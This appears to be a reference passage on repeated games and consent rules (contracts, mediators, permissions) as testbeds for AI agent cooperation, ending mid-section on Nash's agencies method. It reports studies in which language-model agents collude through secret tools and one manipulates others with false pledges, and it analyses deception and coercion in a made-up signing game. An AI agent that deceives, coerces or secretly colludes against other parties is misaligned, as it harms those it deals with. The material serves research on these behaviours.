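# Repeated games as testbeds for cooperation and manipulation among AI agents

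## What are these games, and what does a permission rule add?

In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds and can react to what happened in earlier ones. Economists, political scientists and biologists have long used such games to study why people who could exploit one another often cooperate instead. Computer scientists now use them to study AI agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Today these programs are usually built on a large language model, a system trained on text that reads and writes ordinary language. AI agents have begun to trade, negotiate and allocate resources on people's behalf, and they meet other agents with different goals as they do so. In a simple game, researchers know exactly what each agent could gain or lose from each choice, which they rarely know in a real negotiation.

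In some of these games, some acts or agreements take effect only if another player agrees to them. "Consent rule" is a general term for any such requirement. This section starts with a game that has no consent rule, to help show what adding one changes.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to compare ways of getting language models to cooperate. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

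| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Defecting earns 3 points instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting earns 1 point more in either case, game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. But two players who both defect earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. This game is a social dilemma, meaning that each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate.

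A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, the strategies s form a Nash equilibrium if

u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(s_i′, s_−i)

for every player i and every alternative strategy s_i′, where u_i is the payoff to player i and s_−i stands for what all the others do. Mutual defection meets the condition, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation does not, because a player who switches to defection rises from 2 to 3. The only equilibrium of the single-round game is thus the outcome with the lowest total payoff: 2 points for the pair, against 3 when one player defects and 4 when neither does.

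### What repetition changes

The prisoner's dilemma can serve as the base game, the single-round game that players then repeat. A strategy is now a full plan, with an action for every history of play that might arise. Two such plans recur throughout the literature:

- **Tit-for-tat:** cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the other player did in the previous round.
- **Grim trigger:** cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect in every later round.

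If both players know that round ten is the last, both defect in it because nothing follows. Play in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) states that constant defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. "Subgame perfect" means that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

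Experimenters commonly avoid this by ending the game at random. After each round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability δ, which all players know. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) traces the method to an experiment that Roth and Murnighan published in 1978. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a δ of 0.8 gives five rounds on average.

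Whether cooperation can hold then depends on δ. Take a player whose partner uses grim trigger. If the player always cooperates, it earns 2 in every round that takes place, and its expected total is

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If it defects now, it earns 3 at once. The partner defects from then on, and the best the player can do in return is to defect too, for 1 point a round. Its expected total is

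3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, and so

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus the point the defector loses in each later round. At δ = 1/2 the players expect one more round, so the point gained now offsets the point lost later. At δ = 0.8 they expect four more rounds, so a defector gains 1 point but expects to lose 4. The punishment is also credible, because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too.

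*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) writes the same condition as r ≥ 1 − δ, where r is the value of mutual cooperation on a scale that sets mutual defection to 0 and defecting against a cooperator to 1. For the payoffs in the table, r is 1/2. Tit-for-tat happens to need the same δ with these payoffs, because a player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperation gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round, if there is one.

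Researchers who test AI agents use such thresholds to set up their experiments. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) works out minimum continuation probabilities for several games by checking whether a player can gain by deviating once. Tewolde and colleagues chose δ = 0.8, well above the minimum for their games. They told the agents that another round would follow with 80% probability, but ran every game for 15 rounds and weighted each round's payoff by the probability of reaching it. This keeps chance differences in game length from affecting the scores.

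A δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because defection by both players in every round is an equilibrium at any δ. In their survey of experiments with people, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that most subjects do not necessarily cooperate where an equilibrium would support cooperation.

### The origin of the method

Contests between programs in repeated games go back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod. For the tournament in his *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), experts in game theory from five disciplines submitted 14 decision rules. Each rule played all the others, and tit-for-tat won. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs, described in Axelrod's *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), although the entrants had seen the first results and could design against them. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting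 Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and ran the second contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, but other programs overtook it when the researchers reversed 1% of moves at random or added 209 newer strategies. Tit-for-tat did well partly because the original programs cooperated in about 75% of their moves.

### Three kinds of consent rule

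In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's action takes effect whether or not the other player agrees to it. Repeating the game lets a player respond to a defection, but only in a later round, after the loss. A consent rule gives that player a say beforehand, and it can take three forms.

Under a **permission rule**, a player needs another player's consent to act, as a tenant may need a landlord's consent to sublet. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, built such a rule into two four-player games. They offered an agent a secret tool, such as a private message channel. An agent that accepted then invited a partner, and the tool switched on only if the partner also accepted. A permission rule protects only the players whose permission it requires. In these games, the other two players had no say and did not learn that the tool was active.

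Under a **signature rule**, an agreement binds once every party has accepted it, as in the sale of a house. In this field, a contract is generally an agreement of this kind that moves payoffs between players depending on what they do. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates a market in which 18 language-model agents barter three goods. In one version, an agent can propose a contract with delivery terms, and its partner can sign or reject it. If both sign, the simulation enforces the terms, and a party that breaks them pays the victim 6 units, twice the value of one traded unit. The contracts in *CoopEval* attach a payment to each action, so a player who defects might owe the other a set number of points. They take effect only if all players sign.

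Under an **authorisation rule**, a player gives someone else the power to act for it, as when a shareholder appoints a proxy to vote at a company meeting. In another version of Ng and Shen's market, agents can delegate a trade to a mediator, a third party that follows a published plan when acting for the players who delegate to it. In *CoopEval*, a typical plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The next section covers the theory of why such plans and payments can make cooperation rational.

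Between two players, permission and signature rules can look much alike, since each requires both players to agree. Under a permission rule they agree to a single act, whereas under a signature rule they agree to a set of terms for everyone who signs. Authorisation goes further, because the player who delegates gives up the choice itself and must rely on the published plan.

All three differ from an **announcement**, a public statement of what a player will do that neither affects payoffs nor binds the player. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can announce that it will cooperate and then defect for 3 points. Economists call this "cheap talk". Tewolde and colleagues list it among the arrangements that cannot resolve a social dilemma, because defection still dominates after any exchange of messages. Ng and Shen describe promises in ordinary language as "cheap and unverifiable" for the same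 reason.

Non-binding promises can still influence other players, which makes them useful for manipulation. Manipulation means steering another agent's choice by deception, coercion or unfair pressure rather than honest argument. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reproduces the opening messages of an agent in the role of manipulator, in a game where players contribute tokens. The agent wrote privately to five other players, told each that it was pledging 15 tokens, and urged them to contribute as much as they could. In its notes, it described the purpose as "positioning myself as a cooperative player". A sincere cooperator could have sent the same messages, so an observer would need the agent's private reasoning or later conduct to tell the two apart.

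Consent is also only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. In a simulation, software can carry out a signed contract exactly. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that negotiate their own agreements, and compares contracts ranging from formal ones that compile to computer code to ones in ordinary language. An ordinary-language contract still binds the parties, but somebody has to interpret it again when it is applied, and the parties can dispute what they agreed to.

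### Where to find these experiments

The literature has no single standard "permission game". The nearest established term, "permission structure", comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013), following work by Gilles and others in 1992, describes permission structures in which a player in a hierarchy needs permission from all its superiors before it can act. This requirement determines which coalitions can act on their own. The theory does not cover agents who interact repeatedly and may deceive each other.

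Experiments with consent rules are usually presented as work on contracts, mediation, commitment or negotiation. Some of the relevant work is presented as research on collusion, which is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others. These labels cover different arrangements. A mediator that plays on an agent's behalf takes a decision away from that agent, while a veto gives the agent's partner an additional decision, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

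### An illustrative game

The signing game below is an example made up for this reference. It does not come from any published experiment.

1. Two agents, A and B, take turns. A makes the request in odd rounds and B in even rounds.
2. The agent whose turn it is (the asker) describes its request in writing and may add any message it likes.
3. The other agent (the signer) signs or refuses.
4. If the signer signs, the request takes effect: the asker gains 4 points and the signer loses 1. If the signer refuses, neither gains or loses anything.
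5. Both agents see the decision and the payoffs. Another round follows with continuation probability δ.

Despite its name, the game uses a permission rule, in which one agent signs to allow the other to act. Signing is the cooperative move because the signer gives up 1 point so that the other can gain 4. In a single round, an agent does better by refusing to sign. Over two turns, agents who sign for each other gain 3 points each, and agents who refuse each other gain nothing. If only one signs, it loses 1 point and the other gains 4. These four payoffs rank in the same order as those in the prisoner's dilemma.

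A signature covers only the current request. An asker who writes "sign this and I will sign yours next time" therefore gets a binding signature in return for a non-binding promise. The consent rule prevents the asker from imposing a loss on the signer, but it does not make the asker return the favour, so the agents still depend on repeated play for that.

An asker can manipulate a signer by misdescribing a request. There is little room for this when both agents know that every request is worth 4 points to the asker and costs the signer 1. Suppose instead that only the asker knows the figures in advance, and that an occasional request costs the signer 6 points. Signing such a request leaves the pair 2 points worse off than refusing would, but the asker may still get the signature by presenting it as an ordinary request. The signer has then formally agreed, but not to what it believed it was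 signing. In this version, a signer who agrees to everything is easy to exploit, and a high rate of signing doesn't prove that the agents are cooperating successfully.

Threats are harder to classify. An asker might write, "If you refuse, I will refuse everything you ask from now on." This describes the grim trigger strategy, and an asker who honestly states how it will respond to refusal gives the signer useful information. The same sentence is coercion when attached to the request that carries a 6-point loss, because it threatens to punish the signer for declining something it had good reason to decline. Reasonable observers could disagree about cases in between, such as a threat of ten refusals in return for one. The signer can also apply pressure, for example by refusing to sign a harmless request until the asker promises two favours in return.

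### Why language models can play any of these games

Axelrod's programs could not have played the signing game because they had no input for a contract or a written request. Knight and colleagues describe each program in the second tournament as a function that received six numbers: the opponent's last move, the turn number, the two players' scores, a random number and the program's own last move. It returned 0 for cooperation or 1 for defection. The working part of tit-for-tat was a single line that returned the opponent's last move. A programmer could write a new function for the signing game, but it would be a different player, and comparing the two would provide little information about either.

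Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to increase a reward, have a similar limitation. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers must build both kinds of agent for a particular mechanism, so it is hard to say what would count as "the same" agent under a different one.

A language model can play these games from a written description. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical procedure, although the models it tested are now old. The researchers turned the payoff table into written rules and called the options F and J, so that the names would not suggest which one was cooperative. In each round, they sent both models the rules, the choices and scores from earlier rounds, and a question, and each model answered with one letter. Each game lasted ten rounds.

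Adding a consent rule to this procedure takes another paragraph of text and another question. In *CoopEval*, the model reads the terms of a proposed contract and answers "true" or "false" when asked whether it signs. If every player signs, the model learns from the next prompt that the contract is in force and then chooses a move. This let Tewolde and colleagues test the same six models in four social dilemmas, with and without contracts, mediators and repetition. For the signing game, the prompt would contain the five rules, the record of earlier requests and decisions, and the new request.

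A language model's choice may depend on how the experimenter words the rules, and the model may recognise a famous game from its training text. Tewolde and colleagues therefore left out the names of the games and labelled the actions neutrally. Axelrod's programs could influence an opponent only through their moves, whereas a language model that can send messages can also argue, make promises, mislead and threaten.

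## What does theory predict when players can sign, delegate or refuse?

Contracts and mediators can both make cooperation rational in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where players have no later round in which to punish a defector. Contracts do this by changing the payoffs of each action, and mediators do it by choosing actions on behalf of the players who delegate to them.

### A contract in the prisoner's dilemma

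Suppose two players consider a contract with one clause: a player who defects while the other cooperates must transfer x points to the cooperator. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 2 points, and mutual defection still gives each player 1 point.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | x, 3 − x |
| **Defect** | 3 − x, x | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 3 − x. Against a defector, cooperating earns x and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is therefore strictly dominant if the payment x is above 1 point. The threshold is 1 because, without the payment, cooperating always earns 1 point less than defecting. With x = 2, a lone defector ends with 1 point and its partner with 2. If both cooperate, neither pays.

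The players first decide whether to sign the contract. If it is in force, they will both cooperate and get 2 points each. Otherwise, they will both defect and get 1. Signing is weakly dominant, meaning never worse than refusing and sometimes better, because a player who signs gains a point if the other also signs and loses nothing if the other refuses. But if the players decide simultaneously, mutual refusal followed by mutual defection is also an equilibrium. When each expects the other to refuse, neither gains by signing, because the contract needs both signatures.

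This second equilibrium disappears if the players sign in turn. Once the first player has signed, the second gets 2 points for signing and 1 for not signing, so it signs. The first player can predict this, so it signs too.

### A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma

With a mediator, each player can delegate, cooperate or defect. Under the plan described earlier, the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone.

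| | Other player delegates | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating earns more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns the same as defecting if the other player doesn't delegate, and 1 point more if the other player does. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if only one player switches to delegating, the mediator defects for that player, who still gets 1 point.

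The result depends on how the mediator plays when only one player delegates. If the mediator cooperated in that case too, the other player could get 3 points by defecting, and both players delegating would no longer be an equilibrium.

A mediator can only choose among the outcomes that the game already offers, whereas a contract can create new ones. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, player A chooses between two actions. The first earns A nothing but can bring player B 10 points. The second earns A 1 point and B nothing. Without a contract, A takes the second action. If B commits to giving A 5 points for taking the first, both can end with 5, although A could get at most 1 in the original game. This works only if the players can transfer what they value. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an owner who is attached to an object cannot pass on that attachment by giving the object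 away.

### A theorem that covers both

Theorem 1 of Tewolde and colleagues extends these results to any normal-form game, meaning a game in which each player chooses one action, once, at the same time as the others. Suppose such a game has a Nash equilibrium s*, and that some combination of actions a gives every player more:

u_i(a) > u_i(s*) for every player i.

By the theorem, the players can then obtain the payoffs u(a) in a subgame perfect equilibrium if they have contracts or a mediator. Repetition also makes this possible if the continuation probability is high enough. So does a reputation system in which players change partners every round and see the records of each new partner and of that partner's earlier partners. The combination a need not be an equilibrium of the base game; in the prisoner's dilemma, a can be mutual cooperation, with mutual defection as s*.

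The proof adapts grim trigger. All players follow a plan that leads to a, and if anyone departs from it, they all play s* from then on. Nobody gains by deviating from the punishment, because s* is itself an equilibrium. For contracts and mediators, the players first propose versions, vote on them and decide whether to accept the winner, and the punishment follows within that same sequence:

- **Mediator:** everyone proposes and approves only one mediator, which plays a if all players delegate and otherwise plays s* for those who did. A player who stays out faces opponents who play s*, so it gets at most u_i(s*), which is less than u_i(a). If a different mediator wins the vote, everyone ignores it and plays s*.
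- **Contract:** everyone proposes and approves only one contract, under which a player who does its part in a collects M points from each other player. M exceeds any payoff difference in the game, so doing one's part is strictly dominant. When everyone does so, the payments cancel out. For two players in the prisoner's dilemma, this is the contract described above, with M in place of x.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but it does not rule out bad ones. Tewolde and colleagues note that everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still a subgame perfect equilibrium of their modified games. In the two-player example, this equilibrium looks fragile, because a player who sees even a slight chance that the other will sign does better by signing. It is a more serious worry when players must all choose the same contract from many. The researchers had their agents vote for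 a single proposal partly to avoid this problem.

They also note that some contract designs exclude equilibria with a low total payoff, though the gains may then be very unequal. Because the theorem applies equally to contracts, mediators and repetition, it gives no reason to expect one to work better than another in practice.

### Why the commitment must be conditional

If one player publicly commits to cooperate unconditionally, the other has an incentive to defect and earn 3 points. Tewolde and colleagues therefore list one-sided commitment to a strategy, like cheap talk, among the arrangements that leave defection dominant. Contracts and mediators avoid this problem because they commit a player only if the other is committed too.

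*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) introduced the idea of a mediator who plays for those who delegate. The mediator can ask players for the right to act for them but cannot force them to grant it. Strong equilibria, from which no group of players can gain by deviating together, rarely exist in ordinary games, but a mediator makes them possible in more cases.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) studies conditional commitments more generally. In its example, two divorcing spouses can each be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, for the same reason that delegating to the mediator is. But each spouse has a separate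 lawyer, so cooperation doesn't need a shared third party as long as the lawyers can recognise each other's type.

Conditional commitments can also contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma each commit to do whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment instead of its action. The flexible lawyer, for instance, responds to the kind of lawyer the other side has hired.

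Their main result is that, for any two-player game, a suitable set of voluntary commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself. "Voluntary" means that a player may always decline to commit and instead play the original game. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem, and the folk theorem for repeated games yields the same range of payoffs.

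The range of possible equilibria is wide. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 point by defecting. The theorem therefore covers an equilibrium in which both players cooperate half of the time and only the first cooperates the other half, which gives the first player an average of 1 point and the second 2.5. The first player commits to this voluntarily but earns no more than it would from mutual defection, so a commitment that everyone has freely accepted may still be very unfair.

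### What goes wrong when promises need no acceptance

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely should reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making somebody worse off. If my cooperation is worth more to you than it costs me, for example, you can promise to pay me for it. This suggests that simple promises of payment might work as well as jointly signed contracts.

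Jackson and Wilkie (2000) tested this reasoning in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2005. In their model, players simultaneously announce binding promises of the form "if these actions occur, I will pay you this much", and then play the game. A promise takes effect even if nobody accepts it.

Their leading example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two people can contribute to something that benefits both. Each gets 2 points if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person loses 1 point and the other gains 4. If each promises the other 2 points for contributing, both contributing is an equilibrium, as Coase's argument suggests.

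But neither player wants to make that promise if the other is making it. The first player can instead promise slightly more than 1 point for every contribution, including its own. It would now lose more by contributing, so it doesn't contribute. The second player still does, because the payment slightly exceeds its loss of 1 point. The first player ends up with almost 3 points instead of 2, and the second with almost nothing.

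Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a general test. A player's solo payoff is the most it can secure when it alone may make promises. With two players, an outcome can be an equilibrium of the whole process only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. In the example, each solo payoff is 3, but the players together can never earn more than 4. Every pair of actions therefore fails the test, including mutual cooperation.

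This result depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, a defector must pay slightly more than 1 point to make the other player cooperate, which leaves the defector with slightly less than 2. Mutual cooperation already gives it 2, just enough to match the solo payoff, so one-sided promises can support mutual cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie give a similar case with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Tewolde and colleagues summarise the work as showing that one-sided payments will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but this is true only for some versions of the game.

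One-sided promises have an advantage over a signature rule with simultaneous decisions, because they rule out mutual defection as an equilibrium and the signature rule does not. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, less than the solo payoff of 2, so it cannot be an equilibrium when either player can buy the other's cooperation.

Promises that need no acceptance can also do harm in games that would otherwise go well. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

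| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The pair earns the most, 3 points in total, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. But the row player can promise to pay the column player 20 points if that happens. The row player would now lose 19 points by swerving while the column player goes straight, so going straight is better for it whatever the column player does. The column player then has to swerve and gets 0, while the row player gets 2 and never pays the 20 points.

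Although this promise is formally a gift to the column player, it works as a threat, and the column player would be better off if it could refuse. Requiring its acceptance would let it do so. This is a less obvious reason for consent rules than the need to protect people from costs that others impose on them.

A third player can also help by making commitments harder to cancel. In a two-player game, one player can cancel the other's commitment by promising to return the payment. With three players, one player can commit to pay M points to each of the other two if it takes a certain action. To cancel this commitment, either recipient would have to return 2M while receiving only M. Jackson and Wilkie show that, with three or more players, one-sided promises can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game. The third player doesn't need any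 moves or stake in the game and can simply hold a deposit.

Other research confirms that the rules for making offers matter. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012), rational players cannot reach cooperation by exchanging one-sided offers. They can if an offer takes effect only when the other player makes a matching one. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who make offers in turn can sustain more of the efficient outcomes than players who make them simultaneously, although Jackson and Wilkie thought the timing of offers was largely unimportant.

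### Accepting everything at once or a little at a time

Geffner and colleagues compare two ways of giving players a say over payments. In the first, all players promise payments and then vote on the promises. If anyone votes against, all the promises are void and they play the original game. The following game shows the value of this veto.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
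| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without payments, both players choose A and get 0. Their combined payoff is highest when both choose B, where player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3, for a total of 7. Player 1 needs to promise only 1 point to make this an equilibrium, because that raises player 2's payoff to −2, the same as it would get by switching to A. Player 2 would then be worse off than without promises. If player 2 can void the promises, it can hold out for a better deal, such as a payment of 6 points, which would leave player 1 with 4 and player 2 with 3.

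With this veto, players can reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that leaves everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. Geffner and colleagues consider the veto unrealistic when a promise binds as soon as a player makes it, because players would need the power to cancel one another's binding contracts. This objection doesn't apply under a signature rule, because nothing binds until everyone has signed.

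In their second arrangement, the players make binding pledges in rounds, with a cap on how much each can pledge per round. Another round follows only if all players vote to continue. A refusal ends the pledging but does not cancel the pledges already made, and the players then choose their actions.

In the example, with a cap of 1 point per round, player 1 pledges a point to player 2 in each of six rounds. The payoffs when both choose B move from 10 and −3 to 9 and −2, and eventually to 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, the other votes to stop, and both choose A and get nothing. The cap makes this threat credible because no single pledge is large enough to stop both players choosing A from being an equilibrium. The researchers compare the process to disarmament in small steps, where neither side gives up enough at once to invite an attack.

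They prove that this works for any finite game whose starting equilibrium survives small changes in the payoffs. If the cap is small enough, an equilibrium exists for every division of the highest total that gives each player more than the starting equilibrium did. The condition excludes some games. In one of their examples, both players earn 5 points in equilibrium but are indifferent between two actions, so even a tiny pledge is enough to determine which one they choose. One player can use such a pledge to secure at least 9 points and leave the other with 2.

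Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that players may not find these equilibria. The plans can be complicated, and players who agree on the best total may still disagree about how to divide it. The researchers suggest a default, such as an equal split of the gains. They also point out that anyone can stop after the first small round of pledges, so a failed negotiation cannot leave the players far from where they started. This limits the worst case but doesn't predict which division the players will choose.

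*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) explores a way for players to gain without first agreeing on an outcome. They jointly commit to replace their game with one that has the same strategic structure, but where each outcome leaves everyone better off than the matching outcome of the old game. In Chicken, for example, the two drivers could still disagree about who should swerve, but they would lose less by disagreeing. Each player can therefore accept the commitment whatever it believes about how the other will play.

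### How much deception will a signer tolerate?

In the signing game described earlier, a signature gives the asker 4 points and costs the signer 1, and the agents swap roles each round. Suppose that both agents sign everything until somebody refuses, after which they refuse everything. An agent that signs now loses 1 point, gains 4 in the next round if there is one, loses 1 in the round after that, and so on. Its expected total is

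−1 + 4δ − δ² + 4δ³ − … = (4δ − 1)/(1 − δ²).

An agent that refuses gets 0 from then on, so signing is at least as good when 4δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/4. This is half the threshold for grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, because each point an agent gives up here brings the other agent 4 points instead of 2. At δ = 0.8, the relationship is worth about 6.1 points to an agent about to sign. Both agents refusing everything is also an equilibrium at any δ.

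Now suppose that a share q of requests secretly costs the signer 6 points instead of 1. The signer knows how common these harmful requests are but cannot recognise one until it has signed. Its average loss per signature is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 6 = 1 + 5q.

Signing everything is still at least as good as refusing everything if 1 + 5q ≤ 4δ. At δ = 0.8, this holds as long as at most 44% of requests are deceptive (q ≤ 0.44). If a harmful request takes away 5 points instead of 6, the condition becomes 1 + 4q ≤ 4δ, and the limit rises to 55%.

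| Continuation probability δ | Largest tolerable share if a harmful request costs 6 | Largest tolerable share if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 56% | 70% |

The more an agent expects to gain from a relationship, the more deception it can rationally tolerate. A long future therefore supports cooperation but also leaves room for exploitation, and an agent that signs everything may know that its partner is deceiving it.

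The signer could try to stop the deception instead of tolerating it. Since it sees the payoffs after each round, it can threaten to refuse every request after the first disguised harmful one. An asker with a harmful request can then either describe it honestly and accept a refusal, or disguise it, gain 4 points and have all its later requests refused. At δ = 0.8, if all later requests were harmless, they would be worth about 4.9 points to the asker, so the threat would be just large enough to deter the deception.

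When harmful requests are common, honest agents refuse more requests and gain less from each other. The relationship is worth 4.9 × (1 − q) to the asker, which falls below 4 once q passes about 0.18. When q is between about 0.18 and 0.44, the threat to end the relationship no longer deters deception, but the signer still does better by signing everything than by leaving. Even when the threat would deter an asker, the signer might not want to carry it out, because it would also lose a profitable relationship.

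These figures depend on the signer knowing q and having no other possible partners. A signer with alternatives would tolerate less, because it could leave and still earn something.

### What is the power to refuse worth?

So far the signer has been the one at risk, but the right to refuse also gives a player power. Cooperative game theory can measure this power with the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Let v(S) be the amount that a group of players S can earn without anybody else. Suppose the players arrive one at a time and each receives the increase in v that its arrival brings. The Shapley value divides the total by giving each player the average of this amount over all possible orders of arrival.

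Suppose one player can produce 1 point alone and another produces nothing. The producer adds 1 point whether it arrives first or second, so its Shapley value is 1 and the other player's is 0. If the producer needs the other player's permission, neither can earn anything alone, but together they earn 1. Whoever arrives second then adds the whole point, and each player is second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The right to refuse is therefore worth half of the output to the player who produces nothing.

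*Games with permission structures* (Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, 1991) studies this effect for whole hierarchies. Its first example has a seller who values an object at $10 and two buyers who value it at $20 and $30. The Shapley values are $21.67 for the seller, $1.67 for the first buyer and $6.67 for the second. If the first buyer turns out to own the object, so that the seller needs permission to sell it, the Shapley values become $13.33, $13.33 and $3.33. The first buyer gains $11.67 from its veto, and the other two lose.

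A player who needs permission from every superior keeps less as superiors are added. If the player produces 1 point, it keeps 1/3 with two superiors and 1/4 with three. Under a different rule, permission from any one superior is enough. Adding superiors then weakens each of them, because the producer can turn to another if one refuses. With two superiors, the producer keeps 2/3 and each superior gets only 1/6.

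The model does not allow two players to hold vetoes over each other, so it can describe one round of the signing game but not the exchange of roles. Real bargaining may also end differently from the Shapley value, which is a standard for dividing gains. For example, a player who can make a final take-it-or-leave-it demand might get nearly everything.

Hold-up means refusing something harmless in order to extract a share of the gain. It can prevent worthwhile projects as well as redistribute points. Suppose a project yields 1 point, but the producer must spend 0.6 points on preparation before asking for permission. A producer who expects to hand over half of the yield would lose 0.1 points, so it never starts, and the pair forgoes a gain of 0.4. Agreeing on the division before preparation begins would solve the problem, provided that the agreement binds the player who gives permission.

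Hold-up is possible in the signing game too, even though the agents cannot pay each other. Suppose agent B signs only a share p of agent A's requests but insists that A sign all of B's. When it is A's turn to sign, A loses 1 point by signing and can expect 4p in the next round, if there is one. Signing is still at least as good for A as ending the relationship if 4pδ ≥ 1. At δ = 0.8, this holds down to p = 0.31, so B could refuse more than two thirds of A's harmless requests and A would still do better by signing everything B asks for than by ending the relationship.

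## What did earlier experiments with people and trained agents find?

The theory shows that consent rules can make cooperation rational, but not that players will cooperate. Before language models could play such games, researchers studied this question with human subjects, strategies computed from equations, and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### Nash's agencies method

John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, later designed a game in which players cooperate by handing over their power to act. Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, considered three players who can earn 1 point if they all work together and nothing if each acts alone. Some pairs can earn part of the point without the third player. Nash calls a player who acts for others an "agent" in the legal sense, but "representative" avoids confusion with AI agents.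 Each repetition of the game has three steps:

1. Each player may vote to accept one of the others as its representative. If several players do so, a random draw decides which vote takes effect.
2. One player now represents two, and the third is still independent. These two vote on whether either will accept the other.
3. Whoever ends up representing all three divides the point as it likes.

If nobody accepts anybody, the players usually vote again, but the voting has a small chance of ending. If it ends in the first step, everyone gets 0. If it ends in the second, the pair equally splits what it can earn by itself, and the third player gets nothing.

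This is an authorisation rule, but it protects players less than a mediator's published plan does, because Nash's representative promises nothing and could keep the whole point. The other players are protected only by the game's repetition, which lets them see how a player has divided the point before and stop accepting that player as representative.

In Nash's model, each player sets a demand d. If another player has been giving it an amount u when acting as representative, it accepts that player again with probability

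a = A/(1 + A), where A = exp[(u − d)/ε].

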